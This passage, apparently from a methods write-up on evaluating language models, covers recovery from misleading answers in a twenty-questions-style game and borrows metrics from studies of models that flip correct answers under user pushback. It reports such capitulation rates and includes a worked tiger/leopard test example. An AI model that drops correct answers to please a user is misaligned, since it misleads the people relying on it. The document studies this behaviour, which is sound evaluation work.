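| 3. Does it live wild in Africa? | No | Yes | 32% | 3% | leopard |
| 4. Do its spots form rings with dots inside? | No | Yes | 45% | 5% | leopard |
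| 5. Does it have stripes? | Yes | Yes | 88% | 95% | tiger |

In the clean run, the model is told that the animal has no spots, then that it has stripes, and correctly guesses "tiger" after two questions. The next table shows the game's scores as played and as if the budget had been four questions.

| Measure | Five questions allowed | Four questions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Tiger (right) | Leopard (wrong) |
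| Solved cleanly and still solved | Yes | No |
| Persistence flag | 0 | 1 |
| "Misled" label | No, since there is no error | Probably yes |
| Questions from the false answer to the return | 4 | More than 3 (censored) |
| Extra questions compared with the clean run | 3 | Unknown |
| Model's final probability for the tiger | 95% | 5% |
| False alarm in the clean run | No | No |

Adding one question reverses most of the scores, although the model behaves identically up to the fourth question. The turn-by-turn probabilities show the same weakness in both versions. Leopards live in Africa, so the third reply contradicts the model's top guess, the leopard. The replies now support the tiger as strongly as the leopard, but the model still gives the tiger only 3%. It then asks about the pattern of the spots, which makes sense only if the false reply is true.

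The transcript also shows why judges disagree. From the same four questions, one judge might conclude that the model only followed the false path, while another might count the question about Africa as an attempt to check the leopard and mark the game 0.

### What pushback research can lend

Studies of pushback have to record how answers change over time, and some of their methods also suit searches in which a model asks questions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) uses two rates much like the cave and correction rates in *Room to Reconsider*. The flip rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right.

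The study's two small models flipped from right to wrong answers in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases and recovered the right answer in 12.5% and 14.0%. Flipping and recovering are not symmetric, because a model can flip to any wrong answer but can recover only by finding the single right one. The same holds in a search, where a player that gives up a wrong guess, such as leopard, may move on to another wrong guess, such as jaguar.

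Any recovery rate has to be reported with its denominator. Aamir and Bin Adil divide by the number of questions the model first got wrong, while *LProp* (2026), a study of how agents revise beliefs, also reports "recovery" but divides by all questions. If a model gets 40 of 200 questions wrong at first and then corrects 10, its recovery is 25% by Aamir and Bin Adil's definition and 5% by *LProp*'s.

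Pushback studies also distinguish ways of failing. Lachenmaier and colleagues separate wrong answers that repeat the old error from new wrong answers, and only repeating the old error counts as persistence. Aamir and Bin Adil add a category for models that drop their answer without choosing another, which Llama-3.2-1B did in 8.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 1.4%. A doctor model that abandons a false diagnosis and admits that it does not know the right one has backtracked without recovering, which may be much safer than persisting.

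Their warning about automatic grading also applies here. If the right answer is Mars, a program that searches for that name anywhere in the reply will mark "it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct. This kind of grading underestimated the flip rate by about 18 points for one model and 24 for the other.

Position-weighted consistency is harder to borrow. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, designed it for models that start with a right answer and face repeated challenges. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer at round i is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

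f = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + … + sₙ₋₁γⁿ⁻¹, with γ between 0 and ½.

Because γ is below one half, each round carries more weight than all later rounds together, so the model that is right in the first round where two models differ gets the higher score. This weighting suits advice that a user may act on at once. It also gives a different ranking from plain accuracy. Among the six models that Li and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second on average accuracy across the follow-up rounds, fourth on position-weighted consistency, and fifth on the number of rounds before its first change.

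In a search by questions, the last guess matters far more than the early ones. With γ = 0.4, the best guesses in the tiger game (wrong four times, then right) score 0.4⁴, or about 0.03. A player that thought of the tiger after the second question, then went back to the leopard and stayed with it, would score 0.4. The player that fails would therefore score about 16 times as much as the player that recovers. The turn-by-turn record of right and wrong guesses is worth keeping without the weights, because they favor early guesses.

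### The figures a study should give

A study of recovery should publish at least these figures for each model:

- the number of cases solved in both conditions, only in the clean run, only with misleading answers, and in neither, with the same four counts for two clean runs
- the average number of false answers that the model actually received
- the share of runs that ended on the false path, with wrong guesses separate from exhausted budgets
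- the median number of questions needed to return, with the number of censored runs
- the false-distrust rate in clean runs.

The four counts are enough to calculate both accuracies, the loss and the retention, and the second clean run shows how much of the loss is due to chance. Without the number of false answers, readers can't distinguish a model that resists false answers from one that rarely received any. When a list of candidates exists, the probability on the target is also useful.

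If a judge model decides which runs failed to recover from a misleading answer, the study should compare its labels with human labels and report both the raw agreement and κ. Wang and Mahjoubfar report both for the model that answers questions about dresses, which agreed with a fashion expert on 95.2% of 500 questions (κ = 0.90).
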